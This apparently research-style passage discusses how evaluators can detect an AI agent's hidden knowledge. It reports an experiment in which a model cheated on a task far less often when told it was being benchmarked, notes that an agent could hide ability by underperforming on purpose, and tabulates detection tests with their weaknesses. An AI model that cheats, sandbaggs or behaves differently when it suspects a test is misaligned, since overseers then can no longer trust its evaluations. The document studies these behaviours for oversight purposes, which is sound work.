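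*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that was easy to cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Telling the previous version the same thing lowered its rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one obviously artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

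For an agent with a frozen model, recognising a test would involve an unofficial model. The belief that it is probably being tested helps the agent predict what will happen next, isn't among the official variables, and can change what the agent does. A tester can detect this unofficial model like any other, by keeping the official variables fixed, adding or removing a clue that suggests a test, and comparing the agent's choices. But the tester has to know which clue matters, and a capable agent may notice several.

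Excess performance is especially easy to hide, because an agent that recognises the test only has to do a little worse than it could. Records of ordinary work are harder to distort. To conceal its knowledge of the door in those records, the robot would have to take slower routes on real deliveries and lose the benefit of that knowledge.

### Matching the tests to the four places

Unexpectedly good performance can suggest that an agent has an unofficial model, wherever the model is, but it can't show where. The tests that can locate the model work better in some places than in others.

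| Where the information is | Most suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Latent activations | Probes for concepts that people can name, and an unlabelled search or an activation oracle for others, followed by edits to the activations | The important variable may be missed or misnamed |
| Context | Replace earlier reports with neutral text, or change what they say | The agent may have another copy |
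| Scratchpad | Read the text, then edit it and see whether the next choice changes | The text may play no part in the choice |
| External memory | Read and run the files, then delete or alter them | The agent may rebuild them, or may never have used them |

Inductive-bias tests can show whether the network itself has learned a general rule or a collection of rough ones. They are less useful for a file, because an auditor can run it on new cases.

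Designers would do best to start with the evidence that is easiest to get, which is the record of what the agent chose and what happened afterwards. If the choices track something that the official variables don't predict, designers can clear the files, the scratchpad and the context together. If the tracking stops, they can restore these one at a time to find which one held the information, and then read it. If the tracking continues, the information is in the activations or is coming in through the sensors as the agent works. Covering the sensors one by one would distinguish between these two cases. In the robot's case, it would show that the robot had been inferring the state of the door from the caretaker's trolley.
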